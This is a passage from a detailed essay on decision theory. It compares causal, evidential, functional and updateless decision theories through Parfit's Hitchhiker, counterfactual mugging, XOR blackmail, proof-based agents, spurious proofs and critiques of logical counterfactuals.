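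In MIRI's exchange, Soares concedes that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument could persuade a true CDT follower to use another theory for problems that began in the past. He offers retro-blackmail as an argument for people who haven't settled on a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that the precommitment argument is persuasive because followers of FDT end up with more utility.

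They also argue from the value of information, using the blindfold that an evidential agent would buy in the transparent-box problem. The table gives the expected winnings under all three theories, on the same assumptions as before:

| | With the blindfold | Without it | Value of seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$979,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,010 | $10 |

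Seeing inside the second box is worth $10 on average to a follower of FDT, because the box is empty one time in a hundred and she then knows to take the $1,000. The comparison counts against EDT but not against CDT, whose followers neither gain nor lose by looking. Yudkowsky and Soares say more generally that followers of FDT never expect information to hurt them, because they always act as they would have precommitted to act. They present this as a consequence of the theory but don't prove it.

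### Reflective stability

CDT is unstable because its followers rank paying above refusing before the driver makes her forecast and below it afterwards. A follower of FDT compares a loss of $10,990 from paying with a loss of $990,000 from refusing, and he makes the same comparison in the desert, on the road and at the cash machine. Since his ranking never changes, he has no reason to bind himself in advance.

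Suppose someone in town offers the hitchhiker a drug that would make him follow CDT just long enough to keep his $1,000. His procedure also determines whether he takes the drug, and a driver who forecasts what he will finally do would take that into account. If his procedure returned "take the drug", she would probably have left him in the desert, so he refuses it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar temptation for an agent who has just received a blackmail demand.

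This reasoning suggests why FDT might be stable in general. In a fair problem, where only the agent's behaviour matters, a new procedure could do better only by behaving differently, and an FDT agent could have chosen that behaviour without replacing its procedure.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems", but they don't prove it. They support the claim with worked examples in which they supply the graph themselves. They also report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. That is some evidence for the claim, but the theory's own designers did the searching. It also mainly concerns how much utility followers of FDT get, whereas stability concerns whether they would ever choose to replace FDT.

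Proving the claim would require a precise definition of a fair problem and a general way to work out what would follow if FDT returned a different act. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have neither, and that they don't know whether FDT is the best possible decision theory, or even how to define "best" formally.

The closest formal result concerns a simplified form of UDT that chooses by searching for mathematical proofs. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* considers problems in which the outcome provably depends only on the act chosen. In these problems, the proof-searching agent does at least as well as a given rival, provided its proof system can prove what the rival would do and get. This makes part of the idea of fairness precise, but the agent may need a stronger proof system for each new problem. The result also compares agents only within a single problem, so it doesn't show that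 an agent free to rewrite itself would keep its original theory.

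## Updateless decision theory and the choice of a policy before observing

A follower of FDT pays the driver because, even in town, he counts the outcomes in which she left him behind. Wei Dai had proposed treating observations this way eight years earlier, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The post didn't yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT), according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Under UDT, an agent ranks its options by the beliefs it had before it observed anything, and acts on that ranking whatever it then sees. The traveller pays, as he does under FDT. But a UDT agent also hands over money in cases where, unlike the traveller, it has already lost and gets nothing back.

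### An algorithm and the programs that call it

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial agent, with source code *S*. The algorithm receives an input containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return an output. To compare two outputs, the agent works out what would follow if *S* returned each on that input.

Dai treats the world as a program that runs *S* as one of its parts. If *S* returns "pay" on some input, every program that calls *S* with that input receives "pay", and the rest of its run changes accordingly. The choice also changes programs that never call *S* but contain a differently written subroutine with the same outputs. Dai calls this a logical consequence of the choice, which is much the same as subjunctive dependence in FDT.

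The agent isn't sure which program describes its world, so it has a list of candidates and a utility for each way they might run. It also can't work out every consequence of returning a given output. Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to those consequences, and leaves open how this would work. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the rule. In slightly simplified notation, an agent that receives input *x* returns

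$$y^* = \underset{y}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{h} M(x,y,h)\,U(h)$$

Here *h* is a complete history of how the candidate programs run and *U* is its utility. *M* is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned *y* on input *x*.

In Dai's examples, the letter *S* marks each place where the world calls the agent. Dai later explained that *S* stands for the agent's actual source code, and that the agent has to recognize copies and predictions of itself without having them pointed out. Dai also said this part of the proposal had problems with no known solution.

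UDT models the traveller's world as a short program. The program forecasts what *S* would return on the input "in town" and drives him there if the forecast is "pay". If he arrives, it calls *S* on that input and charges him if the output is "pay". AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) assigns a payoff of 0 to being left in the desert, 10 to a free rescue and 9 to a rescue he pays for. If the traveller starts from the fact that he is in town, he compares 9 with 10 and refuses. Under UDT, he compares complete runs of the program. If the driver predicts perfectly, "pay" leads to 9 and "refuse" to 0. If she is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are 8.91 for "pay" and 0.1 for "refuse".

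### What happens to evidence

As under FDT, the traveller uses the sight of the town only to learn which of his outputs he is choosing. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a forum post on attempts to formalize UDT, puts this as "Observations are for locating yourself".

A follower of UDT can still appear to learn from evidence normally, as in an example from Dai's post. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and she scores more for accurate forecasts. Her best plan, judged before any draw, is to state the share of the remaining balls that is red, which is one half at first and four ninths if the first ball was red. An agent who updated her beliefs after each draw would give the same answers.

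To see why, we can split the prior expected utility of a policy *π* into two parts, depending on whether the agent observes *x*:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(U) = P_\pi(x)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi(U \mid x) + P_\pi(\text{not } x)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi(U \mid \text{not } x)$$

If the agent's planned response to *x* affects neither her chance of observing *x* nor what happens when she doesn't observe it, then it affects only her expected utility given *x*. The response that is best by her prior is therefore also best after updating. The urn case meets this condition because nobody arranged the balls based on a prediction of her answer. Parfit's Hitchhiker violates it because the traveller's planned response to being in town changes his chance of getting there from 1% to 99%.

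### Two copies with different numbers

The original rule, now known as UDT 1.0, finds the best output for the input the agent has actually received. In 2010, Dai described a case where this can fail. Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Without communicating, each must answer A or B. If their answers differ, each gets $10; otherwise neither gets anything. Both copies want to maximize the total.

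| Answer on input "1" | Answer on input "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The best answer for copy 1 depends on what copy 2 will say. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to say A or B, either answer is worth $10 to it. Copy 2 is in the same position. Since they run the same code, they will also break the tie in the same way. If they do it by choosing the earlier letter, for instance, they both say A and get nothing.

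Dai's revised rule, UDT 1.1, has the agent set its input aside until it has ranked every possible mapping from inputs to outputs:

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{h} M(\pi,h)\,U(h)$$

It then looks at its input and returns the output that *π\** assigns to that input. The plans "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" tie at $20. Both copies break this tie before looking at their numbers, so they settle on the same plan. If they choose the one that comes first alphabetically, copy 1 says A, copy 2 says B, and they get the $20.

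A UDT 1.0 agent could also succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to lead it to expect A from copy 1 and B from copy 2, because each copy would then find that its expected answer was the best one. But nothing in UDT 1.0 explains why the agent would expect this. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would also produce the best overall plan, because the agent takes account of logical links between its own choices. The example of the numbered copies suggested that the agent has to compare whole plans explicitly.

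*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes the problem as a game between versions of an agent that receive different inputs. The versions all want the same thing, but they can end up with a bad combination of choices that none of them can improve alone.

A traveller who decides separately what to do by day and by night can get stuck refusing to pay. Suppose he is equally likely to reach town at either time, and the driver rescues only people she expects to pay in both cases. If he assumes he would refuse at night, planning to pay by day gives her no reason to rescue him. It only costs him $1,000 if she rescues him by mistake and he arrives by day, so he plans to refuse. If he instead assumes he would refuse by day, the same reasoning leads him to refuse at night. With a driver who is 99% accurate, he expects to lose $990,000. A traveller who compares whole policies sees that paying in both cases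 would reduce this to $10,990.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov devised a harder test of how far an agent should follow its prior. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega tells you all this and adds that the coin landed tails, so you will gain nothing by paying.

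Before the toss, a person who would pay expects to gain

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, while a person who would refuse expects nothing. Omega doesn't have to be perfect. If it is equally good at recognizing payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever its accuracy is above 50.5%.

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse once they know that the coin landed tails, because paying then only makes them $100 poorer. If asked before the toss, both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, calls this a dynamic inconsistency and notes that it gives an artificial agent an incentive to modify itself. A follower of UDT pays. She learns from the tails result which output she is choosing, but she still gives heads the same weight as she did before the toss.

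Paying Omega after tails is harder to accept than paying the driver. The traveller at the cash machine is alive, and he probably wouldn't be if he were someone who refused to pay. A person who pays Omega after tails gets nothing in return. Only a version of her who saw heads would have benefited, and most people would say that no such version exists.

AlephNeil defends paying by denying this. On his view, every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe, and there is no important difference between a person and anything else that computes the same function. When the coin lands heads, Omega's prediction is therefore another instance of the person who faces the request on tails. This makes the problem equivalent to deciding whether to press a button without seeing how a coin landed, when pressing it costs her $100 on tails and wins her $10,000 on heads. She should obviously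 press it. But someone who thinks there is only one world can reply that the problems differ in the way that matters, because the person facing Omega has seen the coin.

Another defence changes the case so that payers always benefit. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay end up $9,900 richer either way, while people who always refuse get nothing. This answers the complaint that payers benefit only in a world that isn't real. It won't persuade a causal theorist, though, who can say that what you would have done had the coin landed the other way was already settled when Omega asked, and that your $100 did nothing to get you the $10,000.

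*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people would find such recommendations less absurd if they thought of following them as cooperating with their past selves. Before the toss, you wanted to be someone who pays, and paying honors that wish. The recommended acts are the same, but the justification now depends on valuing loyalty to your past self, which a purely selfish agent might not value.

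### Separating policies from logical links

UDT changes the standard theories in two ways. It chooses a policy by its prior, without updating on what it observes, and it counts logical links as well as causal effects. An agent could make either change without the other. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sorts theories by these two features.

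For each variable, a mechanised causal graph adds a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. For the traveller's act, the second variable is his decision rule, such as "pay if in town". Both the driver's forecast and the act depend on this rule.

Drawing the graph this way also avoids a contradiction in some versions of the transparent-box problem. If the predictor had to forecast what an agent would actually do after seeing the boxes, the agent could make every forecast wrong by resolving to take one box if the million was missing and both if it was there. A predictor who forecasts only how the agent would respond to a full box doesn't have this problem, and neither does a driver who forecasts what the traveller would do in town.

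In this classification, an "updateful" agent chooses an act *D* and conditions on its observation. An updateless agent chooses a decision rule, written *D̃*, and doesn't condition on the observation. For causal theories, the quantities to maximize are

$$\text{Updateful: } \mathbb{E}\big(U \mid do(D=d),\ \text{Obs}=x\big) \qquad \text{Updateless: } \mathbb{E}\big(U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\pi)\big)$$

Evidential theories use the same expressions without the *do*. Functional theories keep the *do* but apply it to a graph in which arrows can also stand for logical dependence. This makes six theories. The table gives the verdicts of MacDermott and colleagues, with the desert case added to the transparent boxes because the two have the same structure.

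| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes and desert | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Takes both, refuses to pay | Defects |
| EDT | Takes one box | Takes both, refuses to pay | Cooperates |
| Updateful FDT | Takes one box | Takes both, refuses to pay | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one box | Takes one, pays | Defects |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one box | Takes one, pays | Cooperates |
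| FDT | Takes one box | Takes one, pays | Cooperates |

A follower of updateless CDT pays the driver because his rule was already in place when she looked at him and causally affected his face. No logical link is necessary. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of himself, his rule has no causal effect on the copy's choice, so he defects. A follower of FDT cooperates because the same code produces both players' policies.

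What updateless CDT recommends can depend on where the causal graph places the choice of policy. Suppose the driver predicts the traveller's behaviour from a brain scan taken last week. If the graph places the traveller's policy before the scan, changing the policy changes the scan, so he pays. If it places the policy after the scan, changing the policy leaves the scan the same, so he refuses. In their retro-blackmail case, Soares and Fallenstein place the choice late, when the researcher already has the program's original code. They conclude that updateless CDT still gives in, even though it resists ordinary blackmail.

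The logical links in FDT are harder to measure than correlations or causal effects. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could estimate the figures for EDT by watching similar agents, and those for updateless CDT by assigning rules to agents at random, but nobody knows what experiment would reveal the effects of changing a logical variable. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it requires only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers regard as badly defined.

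Their example is the smoking lesion. According to AlephNeil, a follower of UDT smokes, as a follower of FDT does. AlephNeil's reason is that she chooses her algorithm's output as if nothing else had determined part of its code, and so ignores the correlation between the lesion and her choice. MacDermott and colleagues say that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they group it with FDT because the two seem to rely on the same kind of dependence.

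### XOR blackmail

Choosing a policy using the prior also corrects a mistake that ordinary EDT makes with bad news. In XOR blackmail, a household version of the trading program's evidential blackmail, your house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. Omega, which knows whether you have termites and can predict what you will do, sends you a letter. It says that either you have termites or you will send Omega $100, but not both ("XOR" means "exclusive or"). Omega sends the letter only if this is true.

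With the letter in hand, a follower of EDT pays, as the trading program did, because paying would be good news about termites. A follower of updateless EDT instead compares the two policies by her beliefs from before the letter came, as *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* does:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gets the letter and loses $100 | Gets no letter and loses $10,000 | $199 |
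| Would refuse | Gets no letter and loses nothing | Gets the letter and loses $10,000 | $100 |

She refuses, because a policy of paying costs her $99 more and does nothing about termites. If the letter comes, she can be sure her house has termites, and she still doesn't pay.

A follower of CDT also refuses, since paying has no effect on termites, so the case is a problem only for ordinary EDT. This case and the desert case together show that updateless agents aren't simply more willing to pay. The traveller pays because people who would pay are more likely to reach town, while the homeowner refuses because people who would pay receive the letter nearly every time and people who would refuse rarely receive it.

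### Whose prior counts, and from when

UDT and FDT are hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai among those who explored similar ideas before them. MacDermott and colleagues say a precise comparison isn't possible because neither theory has a formal definition. Dai describes the world as programs, while Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph. The main difference in substance is that FDT's published formula, like UDT 1.0, picks one output for the current observation, so it could fail in the case of the numbered copies. FDT's designers prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which is close to UDT 1.1.

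The son of CDT, the successor that a causal agent would write for itself, also sticks to a policy. But it ranks policies by what adopting them at the time of the rewrite would cause, judged by the original agent's beliefs at that time.

| | Beliefs used in the ranking | An accurate forecast made before the agent existed |
|---|---|---|
| Son of CDT | Those held at the rewrite | Stays fixed when the agent compares policies |
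| Updateless CDT | The prior | Stays fixed when the agent compares policies |
| UDT 1.1 | The prior | Varies with the policy |
| FDT | The agent's credences, without the current observation | Varies with the output |

Suppose a clinic had worked out, before the traveller was born, what his decision procedure would output in town. He would pay under UDT and FDT, but under the other two theories he would refuse because nothing about him could have caused the forecast.

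What belongs in the prior is less clear. The usual calculation uses a prior in which the traveller is stranded and the driver is 99% accurate, but the traveller had to learn both facts. Suppose we start from an earlier time, when he thought he had a one-in-a-million chance of ever being in this situation. That divides the expected losses from paying and from refusing by a million, so paying is still better. The choice of prior matters more if his response in town also affects what happens to him in a quite different situation.

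In a variant of counterfactual mugging, you might meet either Omega or a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega and nothing to people who would pay. Let *p* be your prior probability of meeting the rival rather than Omega. A policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × *p*. Under UDT, you should pay Omega only if *p* was below about 33%. By the time Omega asks you for $100, you know that you haven't met the rival, but UDT still requires you to use your prior probability of meeting it. Two people who face the same request with the same evidence could rightly answer differently because they started with different priors.

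An artificial agent could take its prior from whoever built it. The discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent would imagine a table in which its programmer had listed the best output for every input, judged by what the programmer believed while writing the code, and would give the output listed for its own input. An agent following this rule also pays in counterfactual mugging. The traveller has no programmer, so he needs something like the prior Meacham proposes, the beliefs a person ought to have with no evidence at all. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* criticizes discussions of UDT for putting a huge amount of information about the world into the prior without explaining where it came from.

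### Why a fixed prior removes the motive to self-modify

A follower of CDT has reason to rewrite herself because her ranking of policies changes as events pass out of her control. Under UDT 1.1, the ranking stays the same. Suppose an agent that follows UDT considers replacing itself with a successor. What the agent has done so far, followed by what the successor would do, makes up a complete policy, which we can call *π′*. The agent has already compared *π′* with every other policy, including its own choice *π\**, and

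$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}(U) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}(U)$$

By the agent's own standard, then, no successor could do better.

The argument doesn't work for UDT 1.0. If an agent knew that someone was about to copy it and number the copies, it would want to replace itself with a program that answers A on "1" and B on "2", which would earn the copies $20.

Even for UDT 1.1, the argument works only in problems that are fair in the sense used for FDT. If running UDT used expensive computing time, for instance, a successor that behaved the same way without running UDT could be better off. The argument also requires the agent to keep its prior, its utilities and its way of working out a policy's consequences. *Understanding Trust*, a paper on agents that can modify themselves, argues that a desirable property generally can't be expected to survive self-modification on its own. Any other properties that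 the argument for its survival relies on must survive too.

The agent must also be able to find the best policy. With two possible observations and two possible acts at each of ten steps, it could face 1,023 histories, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to assign acts to them. A real agent would have to use shortcuts, and if it later found better ones, it would have good reason to change how it reasons. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* adds that an agent choosing a policy at the very start may not be clever enough to choose well or to foresee everything it might face.

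Within these limits, UDT is stable almost by definition, so its stability supports it no more than stability supports the son of CDT. An agent that followed updateless CDT with a fixed prior and causal graph would be just as stable, yet it would keep defecting against a copy that had existed from the start.

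## What it means to suppose that one's own algorithm had chosen differently

Under both FDT and UDT, the traveller has to compare the consequences of "pay" and "refuse". But if his decision procedure is deterministic, it has only one output for the input "in town", just as 6288 + 1048 has only one sum. If that output is "pay", supposing that it is "refuse" contradicts a mathematical fact. A supposition that a fixed computation had a different output is called a *logical counterfactual*.

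The traveller doesn't know his output until he has finished deliberating, so paying and refusing both seem possible to him. This explains how he can consider each without noticing a contradiction, but not what would follow from the one that turns out to be false.

The standard theories, EDT and CDT, have related problems. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if an agent's world model is accurate enough to rule out an act, the act has probability zero, and EDT can't condition on it. Adding a little randomness doesn't help much, because an agent that would take the best act only if cosmic rays struck its circuits would regard taking that act as evidence that it had been damaged. CDT needs a causal graph in which the act is a single variable, although many transistors or neurons produce it. But a follower of CDT at least imagines changing one physical event, which doesn't require supposing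 that mathematics is different.

To draw the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares take as given, one would have to recognize the agent's procedure wherever it runs, even if a copy is written in a foreign programming language or its code is deliberately obscured. Partial matches are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. This opponent's choice needs one arrow from the agent's procedure and another from a source of randomness. The driver is harder again to represent, because she has only an imperfect model of the traveller and may never have thought about his procedure as such.

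### Searching for proofs

Proof-based UDT, which Soares and Fallenstein describe, does without the graph. It treats the whole world as a program, E(), that returns an outcome. The agent is another program, A(), that returns a policy, and E() may run or predict A() at any number of points. Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express statements about what such programs return. The procedure is as follows:

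1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and list the available policies.
2. Start with the best outcome.
3. For each policy *π* in turn, check whether PA proves "if A() = *π*, then E() = this outcome".
4. If it does, return *π* and stop.
5. If no policy passes, move to the next-best outcome and go back to step 3.
6. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

Soares and Fallenstein run the proof search on retro-blackmail, without the patch. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are "pay" and "refuse". The search first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0. There is none, because if A() pays, the researcher foresees this and releases the virus. The search then looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0. If A() refuses, so does the copy that the researcher consults, and the virus is not released. PA proves this, so the search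 returns "refuse" without checking the worse outcomes.

With a perfect driver, the desert case works the same way. The outcomes are $0, −$1,000 and −$1,000,000. Neither policy leads to $0, because a payer loses the fare and the driver leaves behind anyone who would refuse. The search finds a proof for "pay" at −$1,000 and stops.

Nobody has to point out the agent's copies, because a proof can identify them however they are written. But the procedure depends on whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can always determine. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not build a working agent. Chance is also a difficulty, because if the driver is only 99% accurate, neither policy guarantees a particular outcome, and there is nothing of this form to prove.

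### Spurious proofs

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. So if Peano arithmetic proves that an agent does not adopt some policy, it also proves that adopting the policy would lead to the best outcome, or to any other. Decision theorists call such a proof spurious.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that always answers "Low". The answers "High", "Med" and "Low" lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Suppose we use the search to find the best answer for this agent. PA proves that the agent never answers "Med", and so it also proves that answering "Med" would lead to 3. The search therefore returns "Med" if "Med" comes before "High" on the list, and gets the right answer only by luck if "High" comes first.

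An agent can also mislead itself in this way. In a well-known example, a program must take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if PA proves the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose PA proves the sentence. The program then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half is true, and the second half is true because it doesn't take the $10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves this about a sentence, it also proves the sentence. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

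MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's study of such agents, *UDT with known search order*. As Soares and Fallenstein explain its result, the best-first search is safe when the agent it evaluates is the search procedure itself. Suppose the search reached a policy that PA proves the agent would never adopt. It would find a spurious proof and return that policy, so the agent would adopt it. PA would then have proved something false, which can't happen if its axioms are true.

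In the example with the money, the search would begin with proofs that an act leads to $10. PA can't prove that taking the $5 leads to $10, because the agent would then take the $5 and get only $5, making the proved statement false. PA does prove that taking the $10 leads to $10, so the agent takes the $10.

The repair doesn't work for the agent that always answers "Low", because that agent isn't running the search. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program would get if it "chose" something else, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it also counts as an agent. Philosophers face a similar question when they claim that a traveller who was always going to refuse would have done better by paying.

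### Forgetting what depends on the choice

The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* examines what it means to intervene on a logical variable in a graph. In CDT, intervening on an act means cutting the arrows that lead into it and then setting its value. Having the agent also forget everything downstream of the act would change nothing, because the act's physical effects are still in the future, so the agent hasn't observed them.

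In FDT's graph, "I am in town" is downstream of "my procedure pays", and the traveller has already observed it. Since he would refuse if he kept this fact, *Operationalizing FDT* has him forget everything downstream of his choice before he sets its value. Cutting and forgetting are separate steps, so there are four possible rules:

| | He keeps the downstream facts | He forgets the downstream facts |
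|---|---|---|
| He cuts the arrows into his choice | Refuses | Pays |
| He leaves the arrows in place | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays |

The post leaves open which of the two rules that pay is better. They can disagree when an earlier cause, such as a lesion, affects the choice, because the rule that doesn't cut the link between the choice and its causes still treats the choice as evidence about them.

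Either rule requires the traveller to know which facts are downstream. The post starts from the intuition that some mathematical facts explain others. The output of the traveller's procedure, for example, seems to explain the driver's forecast, and not the other way round. The post suggests inferring which facts explain which from patterns of conditional independence, as statisticians do with physical causes. Someone who hasn't worked out the traveller's output could learn about the driver's forecast from seeing him pay. Once she knows the output, she learns nothing more about the forecast from seeing him pay, which is what we would expect if the output explains both the payment and the forecast.

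The post discusses several sources for these patterns. One is the agent's own model of the world, provided it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the agent hasn't yet worked out. But an agent that already knows the answers can't learn from them, so it would need to return to an earlier state of ignorance. A *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs longer, could supply that state, since one could look up the probabilities it assigned at an earlier step.

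Under a different proposal, two facts are connected if a proof of one would help prove the other. A proof of what the traveller's procedure returns would greatly help to prove what the driver forecasts, but not to prove that some large number is prime. The proposal works even when all the facts are already known.

None of these proposals yet determines a graph. The first two need someone to choose how far back to go. Conditional independence can also leave the direction of an arrow open, because "A explains B" and "B explains A" may fit the same probabilities. The post expresses the hope that other variables would settle the direction in a detailed enough graph. Its final recipe still has a step that relies on intuition, which, according to the post, a proper formalization would remove.

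### A refuser who can never be in town

A driver who predicts perfectly never takes a refuser to town, so a refuser cannot be there. "If he were in town, he would refuse" and "if he were in town, he would pay" are then both true if we read them as statements of classical logic, so it is unclear what the driver is predicting.

Suppose the driver predicts only whether she will in fact get her money. Neal notes that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, any forecast comes true about someone who takes one box on seeing the million and both boxes on seeing none. The same holds for a payer in the desert, who pays if the driver takes him to town and doesn't if she leaves him behind. She could therefore abandon every payer she met and still predict correctly every time.

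As with the transparent boxes, the puzzle goes away if the driver predicts how the hitchhiker's procedure responds to an input. Here the input is what he would see and remember in town, including that the driver believed his promise. A function has a value for this input whether or not anyone receives it, just as a calculator's program determines the answer to a sum that nobody will type.

If the traveller takes as premises that he is in town, that the driver predicts perfectly and that he refuses to pay, he has a contradiction from which he can derive anything. The proof search avoids this because it starts only from a policy and derives where that policy leads, without the premise that he is in town. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that reasons this way as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing something or was only part of someone's prediction.

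A fallible driver removes this contradiction, but the traveller still has to suppose that his procedure returned something it doesn't.

### Whether impossible suppositions make sense

Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of such suppositions. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime, but they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent in Newcomb's problem reasoned about FDT's output in this way, she could conclude that if she took both boxes, the closed box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and even that it would contain a round square.

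The agent could refuse to draw some of these conclusions, but then her beliefs would no longer obey the laws of probability. While she supposes that FDT returns a different output, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. She is therefore certain of some statements but not of what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they can adapt to FDT a theorem by Joyce that derives CDT from simpler principles about preference. Schwarz adds that this incoherence undermines their claim, because the theorem assumes that beliefs stay coherent under a supposition.

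Suppose FDT in fact returns "pay" in the desert and "one box" in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz also asks whether a traveller who imagines that it returns "refuse" in the desert should imagine that it returns "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem. If so, the traveller might pay the driver partly to protect winnings in a different problem. If not, someone needs to explain why changing one value of a mathematical function leaves its other values the same.

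MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the problem with the sum that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, a world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 might have no atoms or electrons, and so no boxes of money. A discussion under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* raises a related difficulty for updateless theories. An agent who gives weight to coin tosses that went the other way can appeal to a view on which other possible worlds are real, but it is much less clear what view would make sense of mathematical facts that went the other way.

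Abram Demski, who has worked on these theories at MIRI, replied in the comments to MacAskill that logical inductors largely resolve the complaint about incoherent beliefs, because they keep many useful features of probabilities without requiring certainty about everything that follows from known facts. He conceded that so far they have yielded only something close to EDT's conditional probabilities. He considered the remaining difficulty serious enough to seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. If physics is mathematical, a causal theorist who imagines a different act is also imagining different mathematics, and EDT still can't handle an agent that can prove what it will do.

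Most causal theorists would say that Demski's reply overstates the problem for CDT. They can model an intervention as a change to one variable in a simplified graph and ignore the underlying mathematics. A follower of FDT can do the same in the desert case, where everyone agrees on the graph. The two theories differ more when no graph is given, because experiments can reveal physical causes but no comparable test exists for logical ones.

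Schwarz suggests avoiding impossible suppositions. The traveller could suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses in this situation", which is false but not contradictory, since such agents are possible. The driver's forecast would then vary with the kind of agent the traveller supposes himself to be. This is enough to handle the desert case, but it leaves open what else he should imagine changing. People who refuse may also be more selfish or worse at lying, and he would need a rule for which of these differences to include.

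### Which processes run the same algorithm

Even if logical counterfactuals make sense, FDT requires a fact about which physical systems compute the agent's function. MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes each answer and then reverses its sign. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the foreign calculator computes exactly what the ordinary one does. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right.

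The same doubt applies to a predictor who simulates the agent. Under FDT, the agent should take one box if we interpret the simulation's symbols so that it runs her procedure, and both boxes otherwise. A permissive account of computation creates the opposite problem, because if we can match physical states to symbols freely enough, almost anything computes almost everything. If some part of the American economy happened to match the agent's procedure, she would have to consider how her choice of boxes affected the economy.

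Demski agreed that a satisfactory account should not have this consequence and that nobody has such an account yet. He thinks we need facts about computation anyway, because questions such as whether an animal is suffering seem to depend on what its brain computes. He also pointed out that an agent's prior probabilities are already partly subjective, so her judgements about logical dependence could be too. Someone who had made those judgements could then use FDT, but two people following it with the same evidence could disagree about whether to pay the driver.

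MacAskill also objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve their algorithms. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She doesn't run or model anyone's algorithm, so under FDT a Scot should apparently take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of FDT's appeal, since people who favour one box don't usually ask how the predictor makes her predictions.

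One reply is to accept the result. Demski suggested that some problems are Newcomblike for EDT but not for FDT, and was not sure that one-boxing is right against a predictor that uses such weak methods. He also described how nationality could involve some logical dependence. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children that shaped how they reason about boxes. If one of them imagines choosing differently, she might have to imagine the whole 10% doing so. That would change the statistics about Scots a little, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

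### Sharp jumps

The nationality case leads to another of MacAskill's objections. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people take one box and also directly causes money to appear in the closed box. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose someone looks for the condition and puts in the money when she finds it. MacAskill expects followers of FDT to call this a prediction and take one box. We could place a series of observers between the two cases, each understanding less of what they are doing than the last. At some point, a tiny difference in the observer would change what the agent should do under FDT.

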